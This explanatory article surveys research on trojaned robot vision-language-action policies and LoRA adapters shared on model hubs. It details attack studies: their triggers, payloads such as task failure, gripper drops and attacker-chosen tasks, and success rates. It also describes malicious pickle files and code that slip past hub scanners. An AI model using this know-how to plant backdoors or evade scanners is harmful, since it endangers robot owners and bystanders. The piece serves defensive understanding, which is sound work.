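# Trojaned robot policy checkpoints and adapters on model hubs

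## Robot policies, adapters, model hubs and trojans

A robot policy is a trained neural network that turns what a robot senses, and usually a written instruction, into actions. Since 2024, universities and companies have released several of these policies with open weights, so anyone can download the learned numbers, run them on a robot, train them further and publish the result. People share these policies on model hubs, chiefly Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download models. A stranger who uploads a policy may have hidden a trojan, or backdoor, in it. A trojan is behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a trojaned policy could stack cups correctly for weeks, then swing the arm sideways the first time the robot sees a red mug.

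### From a picture and a sentence to an arm command

Most of these policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a 55-billion-parameter model that output its actions as text tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

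OpenVLA, an open model of the same kind, works in three steps, which *OpenVLA* (2024) sets out. A vision encoder turns one camera image into a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small network called a projector converts those lists into the form in which a language model takes in words. The language model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then reads the converted image together with the instruction and writes seven tokens, one for each number in the arm's next command. *BadVLA* (2025), an attack study on this model, lists the seven numbers in this order:

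$$(\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\text{roll},\ \Delta\text{pitch},\ \Delta\text{yaw},\ G)$$

The first three numbers shift the gripper along three axes, the next three rotate it, and G opens or closes it. The shifts and rotations are relative to the gripper's current position and orientation.

OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number in a robot action into 256 equal bins, each with its own token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen it. The robot's software needs this range to turn bins back into motion. For example, yashwanthgowdanm's *openvla_stretch_lora* is an ordinary adapter for the Hello Robot Stretch, with no sign of anything wrong in it. It sets the limits of each translation at −0.05 and 0.05, so bin 192 becomes a shift of 0.025. Doubling both limits would make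 the same bin move the arm twice as far, without changing any weights.

OpenVLA issues about six commands a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. A rollout, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish, often takes hundreds of commands.

Other policies do not use action tokens. π0 (also written pi0), introduced by Black, Brown and colleagues in *π0* (2024), adds a separate network of 300 million parameters called the action expert. This network refines random noise in ten steps into a chunk of 50 successive commands, fast enough to control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. Because each chunk begins from fresh noise, two runs on the same image may give different commands, which makes it harder to compare a downloaded policy with its original. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers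 instead of tokens.

### The policies people build on

OpenVLA was released in June 2024, and a July 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), still describes it as the first fully open VLA model of its size. *Octo* (2024), by Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, introduced a much smaller policy a month earlier, with versions of 27 and 93 million parameters, as a starting point for fine-tuning. OpenVLA clearly outperformed it. π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence, remains in heavy use. In August 2026, its page from Hugging Face's robotics project, LeRobot's *π₀ (Pi0)*, showed 26,860 downloads for the preceding month. Its successor, *π0.5* (2025), is intended for homes and other places the robot has not seen before. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* showed 21,342 downloads and 328 declared fine-tunes,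 compared with 49 for π0. *SmolVLA* (2025), by Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, presents a small model designed to train on one graphics card and run on consumer hardware. Researchers were still building on it in October 2026.

None of the five is the best robot model available today. Physical Intelligence offers its latest models through a hosted service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that completed 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, more than any open VLA model. But only the older policies have many derivatives on the hub, and a person looking for a ready-made policy for a cheap arm will mostly find those derivatives.

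### Why people download a stranger's fine-tune, and what arrives

A base model, the published model from which others make their own versions, rarely does a new job well on a new robot. On its page for π0.5, LeRobot gives the model's intended use as a base for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning OpenVLA required 10 to 150 demonstrations of the task and 5 to 15 hours on eight A100 data-centre processors. Using a model that someone else has fine-tuned for the same arm avoids both the data collection and the training.

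Some re-uploads exist for more mundane reasons. The maker of *pi0.5 base*, an unofficial copy, explains that Physical Intelligence published the weights for the JAX software framework and that the copy converts them for PyTorch. So it is common for an unfamiliar account to offer a slightly different version of a famous policy. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models, about half of which had fewer than 200 total downloads each, and described individuals and small groups who adapt and redistribute base models as an influential part of the ecosystem.

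The download is a folder, or repository, and weights take up nearly all of its space. The OpenVLA Collaboration's *openvla-7b* is 15.1 GB, almost all of it in three weight files. A complete saved set of weights like this is called a checkpoint. The smaller files include a configuration file with the network's shape, tokenizer files for turning text into tokens, and a README that serves as the model card, the description that visitors read. This repository also includes three Python programs. LeRobot's *pi0* has no Python files but adds two short files that specify how to prepare the inputs and convert the outputs.

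Normalisation statistics, the ranges or averages that relate the network's numbers to physical movement, are stored in different places in different releases. qwbu's *univla-7b* has a separate statistics file, while the unofficial π0.5 copy has two that were absent from the original. LeRobot's *policy_preprocessor* specifies how to scale the robot's joint readings and actions. These files deserve more attention than their size suggests, since the Stretch example shows how far a changed limit can move an arm. In the card for *openvla-lora-oft-libero*, SENBAOZHENG warns that different normalisation statistics may change performance and that all the reported testing took place in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The Stretch card lists a final training loss but no success rate, which isn't evidence of malice but gives a downloader little information for judging the policy.

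### LoRA adapters

Many fine-tunes arrive without a full set of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base model's weights frozen and learning only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. If W₀ is one of those matrices, with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. An input x then produces W₀x + BAx, so the correction is simply added to what the base model would have computed. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r. The Stretch adapter has rank 16 and α of 32, so its correction counts double.

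A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it stores 16 × 4096 numbers in each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's size in general as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions.

A file this small can still redirect a policy. In the OpenVLA paper, a rank-32 adapter with 1.4% as many parameters as the model achieved 68.2% success on a set of real tasks with a Franka arm, compared with 69.7% for retraining every weight. That difference is not meaningful with only 33 rollouts per method. Training the adapter took 10 to 15 hours on one A100. An adapter of this size is therefore also large enough to teach the arm harmful behavior.

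An adapter's maker can add BA into W₀ and publish the sum as an ordinary checkpoint, so the downloader sees a full-size model with no visible adapter.

### Trojan, trigger and payload

The trigger is whatever sets off the trojan, such as an object on the table, a patch in the image, a phrase in the instruction, or a particular state of the robot. The payload is what the trojan then makes the robot do. A well-made trojan barely changes the policy's clean success rate, which is the share of tasks it completes when no trigger is present.

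A trojan in a robot policy consists of ordinary weights and contains no code. The policy computes the harmful command by the same multiplications that produce its useful ones. People easily confuse trojans with malware, which is code that runs on the downloader's computer and can do damage before the robot moves. A policy repository can also contain malware, because some weight-file formats can carry code and because repositories such as OpenVLA's include Python files, which users agree to trust when they follow the usual loading instructions.

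Poisoned training data is one way that trojaned weights come about. Shukor and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 481 datasets that members of the public had contributed to Hugging Face, after filtering them for quality and other features. Nothing suggests that any of these datasets was poisoned, but a developer who trains on contributed data could in principle publish a trojaned policy unknowingly. A clean published dataset does not prove that the weights are clean, because an attacker who controls the training can plant a trojan by altering the training objective.

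### How attack studies keep score

Papers on trojans report an attack success rate (ASR), and they define it in different ways. *BadVLA* compares the attacked policy with an unattacked baseline, each with and without the trigger in view:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)\times 100\%$$

SR is the share of tasks completed, the subscripts mean with (w) and without (w/o) the trigger, and the hats mark the baseline. The first factor measures how much the trigger reduces success. It divides by the baseline's success with the trigger present because an unfamiliar object in the scene may also hinder a clean policy. In one set of tests, a mug lowered the baseline's success from 96.7% to 93.3%. The second factor lowers the score if the attack has harmed the policy's normal performance.

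In one of *BadVLA*'s cases on LIBERO, the baseline completed 96.7% of tasks both with and without the trigger. The attacked policy completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it. The ASR is therefore (1 − 0/96.7) × (95.0/96.7), or 98.2%.

The missing 1.8% comes entirely from the attacked policy's slightly lower clean success; with the trigger present, it failed every time. The ASR falls when clean success drops, so a policy that fails at everything scores zero. On another model, SpatialVLA, the attacked policy completed no triggered task, but the ASR was only 87.5% because clean success had fallen from 80% to 70%.

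The larger problem for someone responsible for a robot is that the attack success rate counts any task failure as a success for the attacker. An arm that freezes, one that drops the cup and one that strikes a bystander all count the same, so the 98.2% measures how reliably the trigger makes the task fail, not whether the attacker can choose a particular harmful act. The rate can also understate the danger, because it excludes cases where a triggered robot endangers somebody but still finishes its task.

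### Who uploads, who downloads, and what each can see

An attacker could fine-tune π0.5 for a popular arm, hide a trojan in it and publish it as an improvement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, studied the equivalent attack on text models and pointed out that the attacker wants the upload to be useful so that it spreads. One of their trojaned coding adapters named Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, while the clean adapter never did. The trojaned adapter scored 0.194 on a coding test, and the clean one scored 0.198. In *BadVLA*, the victim is instead a customer who pays an outside service to train a policy, but the attacker still controls the training and the victim still receives the weights.

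The uploader knows the base model in full, as well as the trigger and the payload, but normally does not know the room where the robot will operate, the robot's cameras, or the speed limits in its controller. The trigger must therefore appear in that room by chance, or someone must bring it there.

The downloader can read every file and every weight, look up the account's other uploads, and run the policy as often as time and hardware allow. The downloader does not know the trigger or how the policy was trained. If the uploader publishes a training record, the downloader has to take it on trust. Reading the weights does not help much. Liu and colleagues state that users have no direct way to verify whether someone has tampered with an adapter's weights. The uploader also declares which base model was used. If that declaration is true, the original is public, and the downloader can fetch it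 and subtract one set of weights from the other.

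## What published trojans make a robot do

Researchers have planted many payloads in robot policies, from an aimless loss of control to a whole task chosen by the attacker. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting trojans while a robot is running, shows three payloads on one LIBERO task, in which the arm should put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under an attack called BadVLA, the arm moves away from both. Under GoBA, it picks up a box labelled as toxic and carries that instead. Under DropVLA, it reaches for one of the right objects, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task.

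An examiner who knows only one of these payloads may test for the wrong thing.

### Making the task fail

*BadVLA* describes a trojan designed only to make the robot fail its task. Its developers tested four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for a different LIBERO task suite, with three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the trojaned policies completed between 93.3% and 100% of their tasks. With a trigger in view, they completed none in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and suite, and 5% in the other two. The developers also trojaned SpatialVLA and tested it in another simulator, SimplerEnv. It completed 70% of attempts on each of three tasks without a trigger, and none with one.

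The paper gives no trial counts. The OpenVLA percentages move in steps of about 1.7 points, which would fit 60 rollouts per figure. The SpatialVLA percentages move in steps of 10 points, which would fit 10 rollouts. Ten rollouts are enough to show that the trigger works, but far too few to show that the model kept its clean performance.

The trojan lies in the part of the policy that processes images. A clean OpenVLA converts a picture into nearly the same internal features, which are long lists of numbers, with or without the trigger. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the trojaned policy, it is 0.21. The layers that choose the actions have learned to work only with features from ordinary scenes, so when the trigger appears, their commands go wrong in ways that nobody planned.

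The attack is hard to spot from the robot's motion. The arm starts normally, small errors accumulate from one command to the next, and eventually the gripper misses the object. To an onlooker, this would look like an ordinary failed rollout, which a policy with a 95% clean success rate produces about once in every twenty attempts anyway.

Further training on a new task may not remove a trojan. *BadVLA* retrained each trojaned policy on the other LIBERO suites, and the policies still failed when the trigger appeared. The attack success rate after retraining ranged from 71.2% to 100%. The 71.2% reflects poor performance without the trigger. That policy completed only 70% of clean attempts, and a policy with that clean success rate would score 71.2% even if it failed every triggered attempt. A later attack, INFUSE, is designed mainly to survive further training.

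### Pursuing a different goal

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set out to make the robot perform a specific task. In their main GoBA experiments, the trigger is a box with a toxic warning label, and the payload is to pick up that box and put it on the right side of the work surface. They sorted the triggered rollouts by whether the arm touched nothing, tried to move the box and failed, or finished the attacker's task. Averaged over four LIBERO suites, π0 finished the attacker's task in 97.0% of triggered rollouts and OpenVLA in 58.4%.

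OpenVLA did not do the user's task in the remaining rollouts. It failed that task at least 97.5% of the time in every suite, and in 33% to 41% of rollouts it went for the box but could not complete the move. *BadVLA*'s formula gives the attack on OpenVLA a score of 99.6%, 41 points higher than the share of rollouts in which the robot achieved the attacker's goal.

The more capable policy was therefore more useful to the attacker, probably because a policy that grasps well for its owner also grasps well for the attacker. Another test by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. When the trigger object was a knife, which is hard for the gripper to pick up, OpenVLA finished the attacker's task only 25.6% of the time and tried without finishing in 59.0% of rollouts. None of this was visible in the clean success rate, which fell by 0.3 points in one case and rose slightly in the other seven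 compared with the untrojaned policies.

π0's high score also bears on a claim about architecture. An, Luo and colleagues, in *FlowHijack*, argue that attacks designed for policies with action tokens cannot be applied directly to policies like π0, which generate continuous motion, and they present an attack made for the latter. But GoBA worked better on π0 than on OpenVLA without any such tailoring. A buyer should not treat continuous output as protection.

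*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more ambitious attack called BackdoorVLA. When a certain object appears in the scene and a certain phrase appears in the instruction, the policy is meant to drop the user's task and carry out a long sequence of actions of the attacker's choosing. It did so in 58.4% of triggered rollouts on average, across three models and four LIBERO suites. (GoBA's figure for OpenVLA is the same by coincidence.) Rates varied widely by model and suite. OpenVLA followed the attacker's sequence every time on the suite that varies the objects, while π0-fast, a version of π0 with action tokens, did so in only 10% of rollouts on the suite that varies the goals. On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, the three models averaged 28.1%.

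The trojaned policies' clean success rates averaged 87.6% for OpenVLA, 75.5% for π0-fast and 61.0% for SpatialVLA, so a mediocre score doesn't rule out a trojan in a downloaded policy.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report in *ATAAT* that a trigger in the camera image produced the attacker's intended behaviour more than 80% of the time. *BEAT* targets agents in which a vision-language model plans the robot's steps. Once such an agent sees the trigger object, it keeps following the attacker's plan.

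### One wrong act at a chosen moment

An attacker may need to control only a small part of a task. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a policy that opens its gripper on cue and otherwise does what the user asked. The paper was first titled *TabVLA*, and Li and colleagues use that name when they test the attack. The results here come from the latest version, dated February 2026.

In the simulated tests on OpenVLA, the researchers switched on the trigger just after the arm lifted an object and counted the attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. They ran each 200-rollout test on three separately trained policies. A red mark in the camera image opened the gripper in 98.7% to 99.8% of rollouts, usually within 10 milliseconds of simulated time. The trojaned policies kept at least 98.5% of the clean policy's success rate.

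This payload is a particular problem for household and factory robots because the same act can be harmless when the gripper is holding a sponge and dangerous when it is holding a kettle.

The trojan also carried over to tasks it was not trained on. When Xu and colleagues trained it on one LIBERO suite and tested it on another, the gripper opened in 96.3% of the 134 rollouts in which the arm lifted an object. An attacker could therefore plant this behavior without knowing exactly what task the downloader plans to use the robot for.

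### Freezing and drifting

Another trojan stops the arm altogether. Experimenters running SmolVLA on a real pick-and-place task added three poisoned episodes (recorded demonstrations that an attacker has tampered with) to 320 clean ones in its training data. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the arm locked its joints in one position and success fell to 0%. With only one poisoned episode, the arm still moved but completed just 6.7% of triggered attempts, with an equally large margin of error. The trigger word worked at the beginning, middle and end of the instruction.

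Clean success stayed near 50% at every level of poisoning. When a policy fails half its ordinary attempts, it is hard to tell which failures a trojan caused. But a locked arm looks different from a missed grasp, so a tester will learn more by watching the rollouts than by only counting successes.

Three episodes is also a very small amount of data to slip past somebody who trains on public contributions, as SmolVLA's own developers did.

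*SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, describes a trojan designed to cause a gradual error instead. Many policies send the arm a chunk of commands and do not use a new camera image until the chunk ends. If each command moves the arm relative to its last position, small errors add up over the chunk. In a chunk of 50 commands, an error of half a millimetre per command would leave the gripper 25 millimetres off target. No single command looks abnormal, so a monitor that checks commands one at a time could miss the drift.

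### What sets a trojan off

Most of these trojans respond to something in the camera's view. *BadVLA* found in simulated tests that an artificial block of pixels and an everyday mug worked about equally well as triggers. The mug is more worrying for a buyer because a kitchen may contain one by chance.

Trojans differ in how closely an object must match the original trigger. DropVLA still worked when the red mark changed shape, doubled in size or became mostly transparent. But when the researchers moved the mark to the centre of the image, the trojan's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% in policies trained on an image trigger alone. GoBA was more sensitive to size. With a packet of cookies as the trigger, a packet of a different size usually failed to set off the trojan, though Zhou and colleagues could plant one that responded to a packet with a thousandth of the original volume. An examiner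 who puts a red mug on the table and sees nothing odd therefore can't rule out a trojan that responds to a different red mug, or to the same mug in another place.

The evidence on trigger words conflicts. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests of BackdoorVLA, a phrase alone produced the attacker's sequence in 66.7% of rollouts, an object alone in 46.2%, and the two together in 58.4%. Xu and colleagues found that words worked as well as images when enough of the training data was poisoned, but worked erratically when less was. In one test with less poisoned data, three separately trained policies responded 66.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 57.3 points, which is consistent with two policies responding nearly every time and one hardly ever.

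The erratic results are little reassurance to someone judging a finished download. They matter when an attacker can add only a few examples to another person's data, but an uploader who trains the policy has no such limit and can check that the trigger works before publishing.

The latest results on DropVLA show that the attack can work with only an image patch, although *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes it as needing the patch and particular words at the same time. In policies trained with both, removing the words left the attack's success rate at 100%, while removing the patch cut it to 1%. Rewording the instruction would therefore not have protected the user.

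Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the arm's starting pose as the trigger. The joints begin at slightly unusual angles, and nothing foreign appears in the scene. The researchers tested SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA, ACT and Diffusion Policy on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, with 100 trials on each of five real tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. The attack success rate, here the rate at which the trigger made the task fail, ranged from 89.5% to 98.3%. Task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 points.

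Guo and colleagues attribute this reliability to the joint readings, which stay the same when the lighting or the camera angle changes. That explanation fits π0 and SmolVLA better than the original OpenVLA, which receives no joint readings. Unless the researchers added them, OpenVLA would have had to recognise the pose from the camera image.

The attack scenario involves a maintenance technician who sets the arm's starting pose while servicing the robot. A stranger who uploads a policy has no such access and would need an accomplice, or somebody to start the arm in that pose by chance. Examiners who test from a single home position leave triggers that depend on other starting poses untested.

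### A trojan in a separate module

Zhou and colleagues describe a different design in TrojanRobot, which adds a module in front of the policy's image encoder to interfere with what the policy perceives. They demonstrated the attack on a physical UR3e arm, with 18 task instructions and policies based on four vision-language models.

This design should be easier to find in a download. The repository has to include the extra network, and something has to load it, so the file list or the model's structure will differ from the declared base model's. The other trojans described so far change the values of the policy's existing weights, which leaves the file list and layer names unchanged.

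### From simulation to real robots

Most of the near-perfect scores come from simulation. On real robot arms, scores range from 20% to nearly 100%, and the attacks rank in a different order than in simulation.

| Attack | Payload | Triggered result in simulation | Triggered result on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Task failure | OpenVLA completed 0–5% of tasks | 54.4–76.2% attack success, SO-101, 100 trials per task |
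| GoBA | Moves a marked box | Goal reached in 97.0% (π0) and 58.4% (OpenVLA) | No real-arm test |
| BackdoorVLA | Attacker's action sequence | 58.4% on average over three models | 50%, Franka arm, 200 trials |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 98.7–99.8%, 200 rollouts per test | 20%, Franka arm, 200 trials |
| State Backdoor | Task failure | 43.2–90.1% attack success | 89.5–98.3% attack success, SO-101, 100 trials per task |
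| SmolVLA trigger word | Freezing | No simulated test | 0% of tasks completed |

The real-arm figures for BadVLA come from Guo and colleagues, who rebuilt it to compare it with their own attack. They did the same with TrojanRobot and measured 35.8% to 71.2%. The three attacks scored about the same in their LIBERO tests, so the pose trigger's advantage appeared only on hardware.

Their percentages are given to a tenth of a percent, which a single set of 100 trials cannot produce, so the number of trials behind each figure is unclear. Their attack success rate must also leave out some failures. In the longest LIBERO suite, the trojaned Diffusion Policy completed 46.1% of clean tasks and so failed 53.9%, yet its attack success rate with the trigger was only 43.2%. The real-arm figures may leave out some failures too.

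BackdoorVLA provides the strongest evidence of targeted control on a physical robot arm. Li and colleagues trained two trojaned π0-fast policies, one to throw a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish and the other to put it on a plate. The user's instruction was about a blue cup, but with the trigger present, the arm carried out the attacker's task half the time. The same policies completed 60% of their clean tasks.

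DropVLA lost most of its effect on hardware. The trigger was a stationary blue cube, but its position in the camera image shifted as the arm moved. Xu and colleagues link the 20% result to the sensitivity to position they had seen in simulation. Li and colleagues also report 20% for this attack, under its old name. Both papers use the same arm, policy, tasks and number of trials, and they share several authors, so they probably describe the same trials and should count once.

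A 20% drop rate is still serious for a robot that works all day. If the cube stayed on the bench and each attempt carried an independent 20% chance of a drop, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated attempts also help a tester find the trojan, but only if the right trigger is in view.

### A trojaned adapter on a robot car

The published case closest to a trojaned robot adapter involves a language model instead of a VLA model. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, assume that an attacker shares a trojaned LoRA adapter and a robot builder unknowingly loads it. The robot runs on ROS 2, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's parts. A user types an instruction, and the language model turns it into a structured command with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. A second program sends that command to the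 wheels.

The researchers made trojaned adapters for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The trigger was the phrase "robot car". In their example, an instruction to move the car forward produces a forward command, while an instruction to move the robot car forward produces a left turn. The left turn is a valid command, so the software that receives it has no basis for rejecting it.

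A user could easily type that phrase, so the attacker wouldn't need an accomplice to trigger the trojan. But a tester who happened to use the phrase would discover the trojan within minutes, which a rarer phrase would prevent.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested the adapters in Turtlesim, a simple ROS 2 simulator, and on a small Yahboom robot car. The trigger produced the attacker's command 83% of the time on average, and the models handled more than 93% of clean instructions correctly. The models still responded in under a second. The researchers also tried a trojan that altered only the intermediate sentence, such as "turn left", that the model wrote before the structured command. This did not reliably change the command the robot carried out, so a log of the final commands is better evidence than a log of the model's explanations.

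They then added a second language model, Llama-3-8B, as a defence. It compared the user's instruction with the proposed command and blocked the command if the two did not match. This cut the attack success rate from 83% to 20%, but raised the delay between instruction and movement to 8 or 9 seconds.

The defence would be hard to transfer to a VLA model. Checking every command for that long would stall the arm. A language model can also detect that a left turn contradicts an order to go forward, but a shift of a few millimetres is neither consistent nor inconsistent with an order to put a cup on a plate.

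BadVLA, BackdoorVLA and DropVLA all used LoRA to plant their trojans, so a change small enough to fit in an adapter can hold a trojan in a VLA model. None of the three tested a victim who downloads the adapter as a separate file, but the arithmetic inside the policy would be the same. Research on text models has examined the internals of trojaned adapters more closely.

### Reports from public hubs

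None of these studies describes a behavioural trojan found in a robot policy on a public hub. Researchers made the trojaned policies for their own experiments and did not set out to search the hubs for existing ones, so the lack of reports is little evidence that the hubs are clean. Owners could also miss a trojan, since someone whose robot arm drops a cup once a month would probably blame the gripper or the lighting before suspecting the weights.

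Some attack material on Hugging Face is openly labelled. Zhou and colleagues published their poisoned demonstrations there as BadLIBERO so that others could reproduce their results. A policy whose model card lists that dataset among its training data should not control a robot outside a laboratory.

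## Checking whether the files can run code

Before judging how a policy behaves, a downloader should check whether its files can run code on the computer that loads them. The tools for this check are better developed than those for finding a trojan in the policy. The check matters for the robot too, because malware on the computer that controls the robot could send it commands.

### Pickle and safetensors

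PyTorch, the software framework behind many open robot policies, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing data. A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import a function from a Python module on the user's computer, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. A normal file uses them to rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run operating system commands during loading, before the policy produces any action.

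Pickled weight files usually end in .bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt or .pkl. PyTorch can load them in a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which accepts arrays of numbers and simple data types and blocks other imports.

Hugging Face created safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, type and shape of each array, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file can't run code unless the loading software has a bug. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the format had passed a security audit and that Hugging Face's transformers library would install it by default. If a repository offers the same weights in both formats, the downloader can take only the safetensors file.

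### Code that comes with the weights

A file that stores only weights still needs a program to define the network they belong to. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that users then have to trust whoever supplies that program.

For many models, the uploader supplies code that runs when the model is loaded. A user who loads OpenVLA through transformers, for example, sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. Such code is common, so a request to trust it is not in itself a sign of malice. One of the paper's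 attack scenarios closely resembles the republished trojan: someone copies a harmless model, adds malicious code to its Python files and uploads the result as an enhanced version.

Someone fine-tuning OpenVLA has little reason to change the code that defines the network. A downloader can compare the Python files with OpenVLA's own, or load the new weights with the original code instead of the uploader's. Pinning the download to one version of the repository also helps, because otherwise someone who takes over the uploader's account could change the code after the downloader has read it.

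Policies in LeRobot's format avoid most of this problem, because their code comes from the LeRobot library that the user has already installed. But Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes how developers can also distribute a new type of policy as a plugin package, without submitting it to LeRobot's maintainers. Installing a plugin means running its author's code, and a scan of the model repository will not cover a package hosted elsewhere. The same is true of a setup script that visitors download from another site by following a README's instructions.

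### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone commits a change, using the open-source antivirus program ClamAV. A second scanner reads the instructions in each pickle file without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. A third looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders accidentally left in their files, which mainly protects the uploaders.

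Three outside companies add their own scan results. Protect AI's Guardian looks for known exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. In October, VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was connecting its analysis to the hub. Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads* reports that visitors now see VirusTotal's results before downloading, with a link to a public report if it detects something unsafe. ClamAV once missed pickle exploits, but Cisco has since extended it to detect malicious code in .pt and .pkl files.

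The hub displays the scanners' most severe verdict. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

A file can also be labelled "Safe" when no scanner supports its format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded six working exploits for Keras, a neural-network library, and Skops, a tool for sharing simpler models. The flaws behind these exploits had been public for several weeks. Three exploits were labelled "Unsafe", one stayed in a queue without a verdict, and two were labelled "Safe". None of the scanners supported the format of those two files, yet Protect AI reported "No issue" for both. Harmless Keras models that contained a small custom function were labelled "Unsafe".

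Robot policies rarely use either format, but people who download them see the same labels. These labels influence people. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

Malicious pickle files can get past the scanners too. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded one to a test repository on Hugging Face and the scanners did not detect it. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof.

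### How much malicious code researchers have found

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) provides the best recent count of malicious models. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, including 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones.

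Few of these were working attacks on the public. Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 and two of the later 105 as real-world malware. Many of the others were probably tests by security researchers.

One of the real attacks was disguised as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kB, so anyone who had checked the file size would have known something was wrong. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. None of the platform's scanners detected it during its three days on the hub, and its download counter reached 108.

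The other real attack in the first group was disguised as a LoRA adapter. Its two files had names typical of pickled adapter weights, and loading them collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Someone trying out small adapters for a robot arm could easily load such a file, so an adapter in pickle format deserves suspicion even if it is small.

Protect AI's figures are much higher, but they are counts of warnings, and most warnings of this kind are false alarms. By April 2025, it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, that is nearly 4% of the repositories, roughly 90 times the rate that Ali and Case found. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, the scanners together flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed only eight as malicious.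 A warning is therefore a reason to inspect the file or choose another, but it doesn't prove an attack.

### What running the model adds

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads a model in an isolated process, feeds it an artificial input and records its system calls, such as those that open a file, start a program or connect to a network. It separates the model's calls from those of the surrounding software, then compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Because the tool checks what the code does, disguising the code makes less difference. It detected all 29 published disguises that Ali and Case tried, and none of the other scanners detected all of them.

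The table compares it with four scanners that read files without running them, including PickleScan, which is part of Hugging Face's pipeline. It covers the 41 malicious models from the hub and a separate test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Caught, of 41 from the hub | Caught, of 84 in the test set | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
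| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

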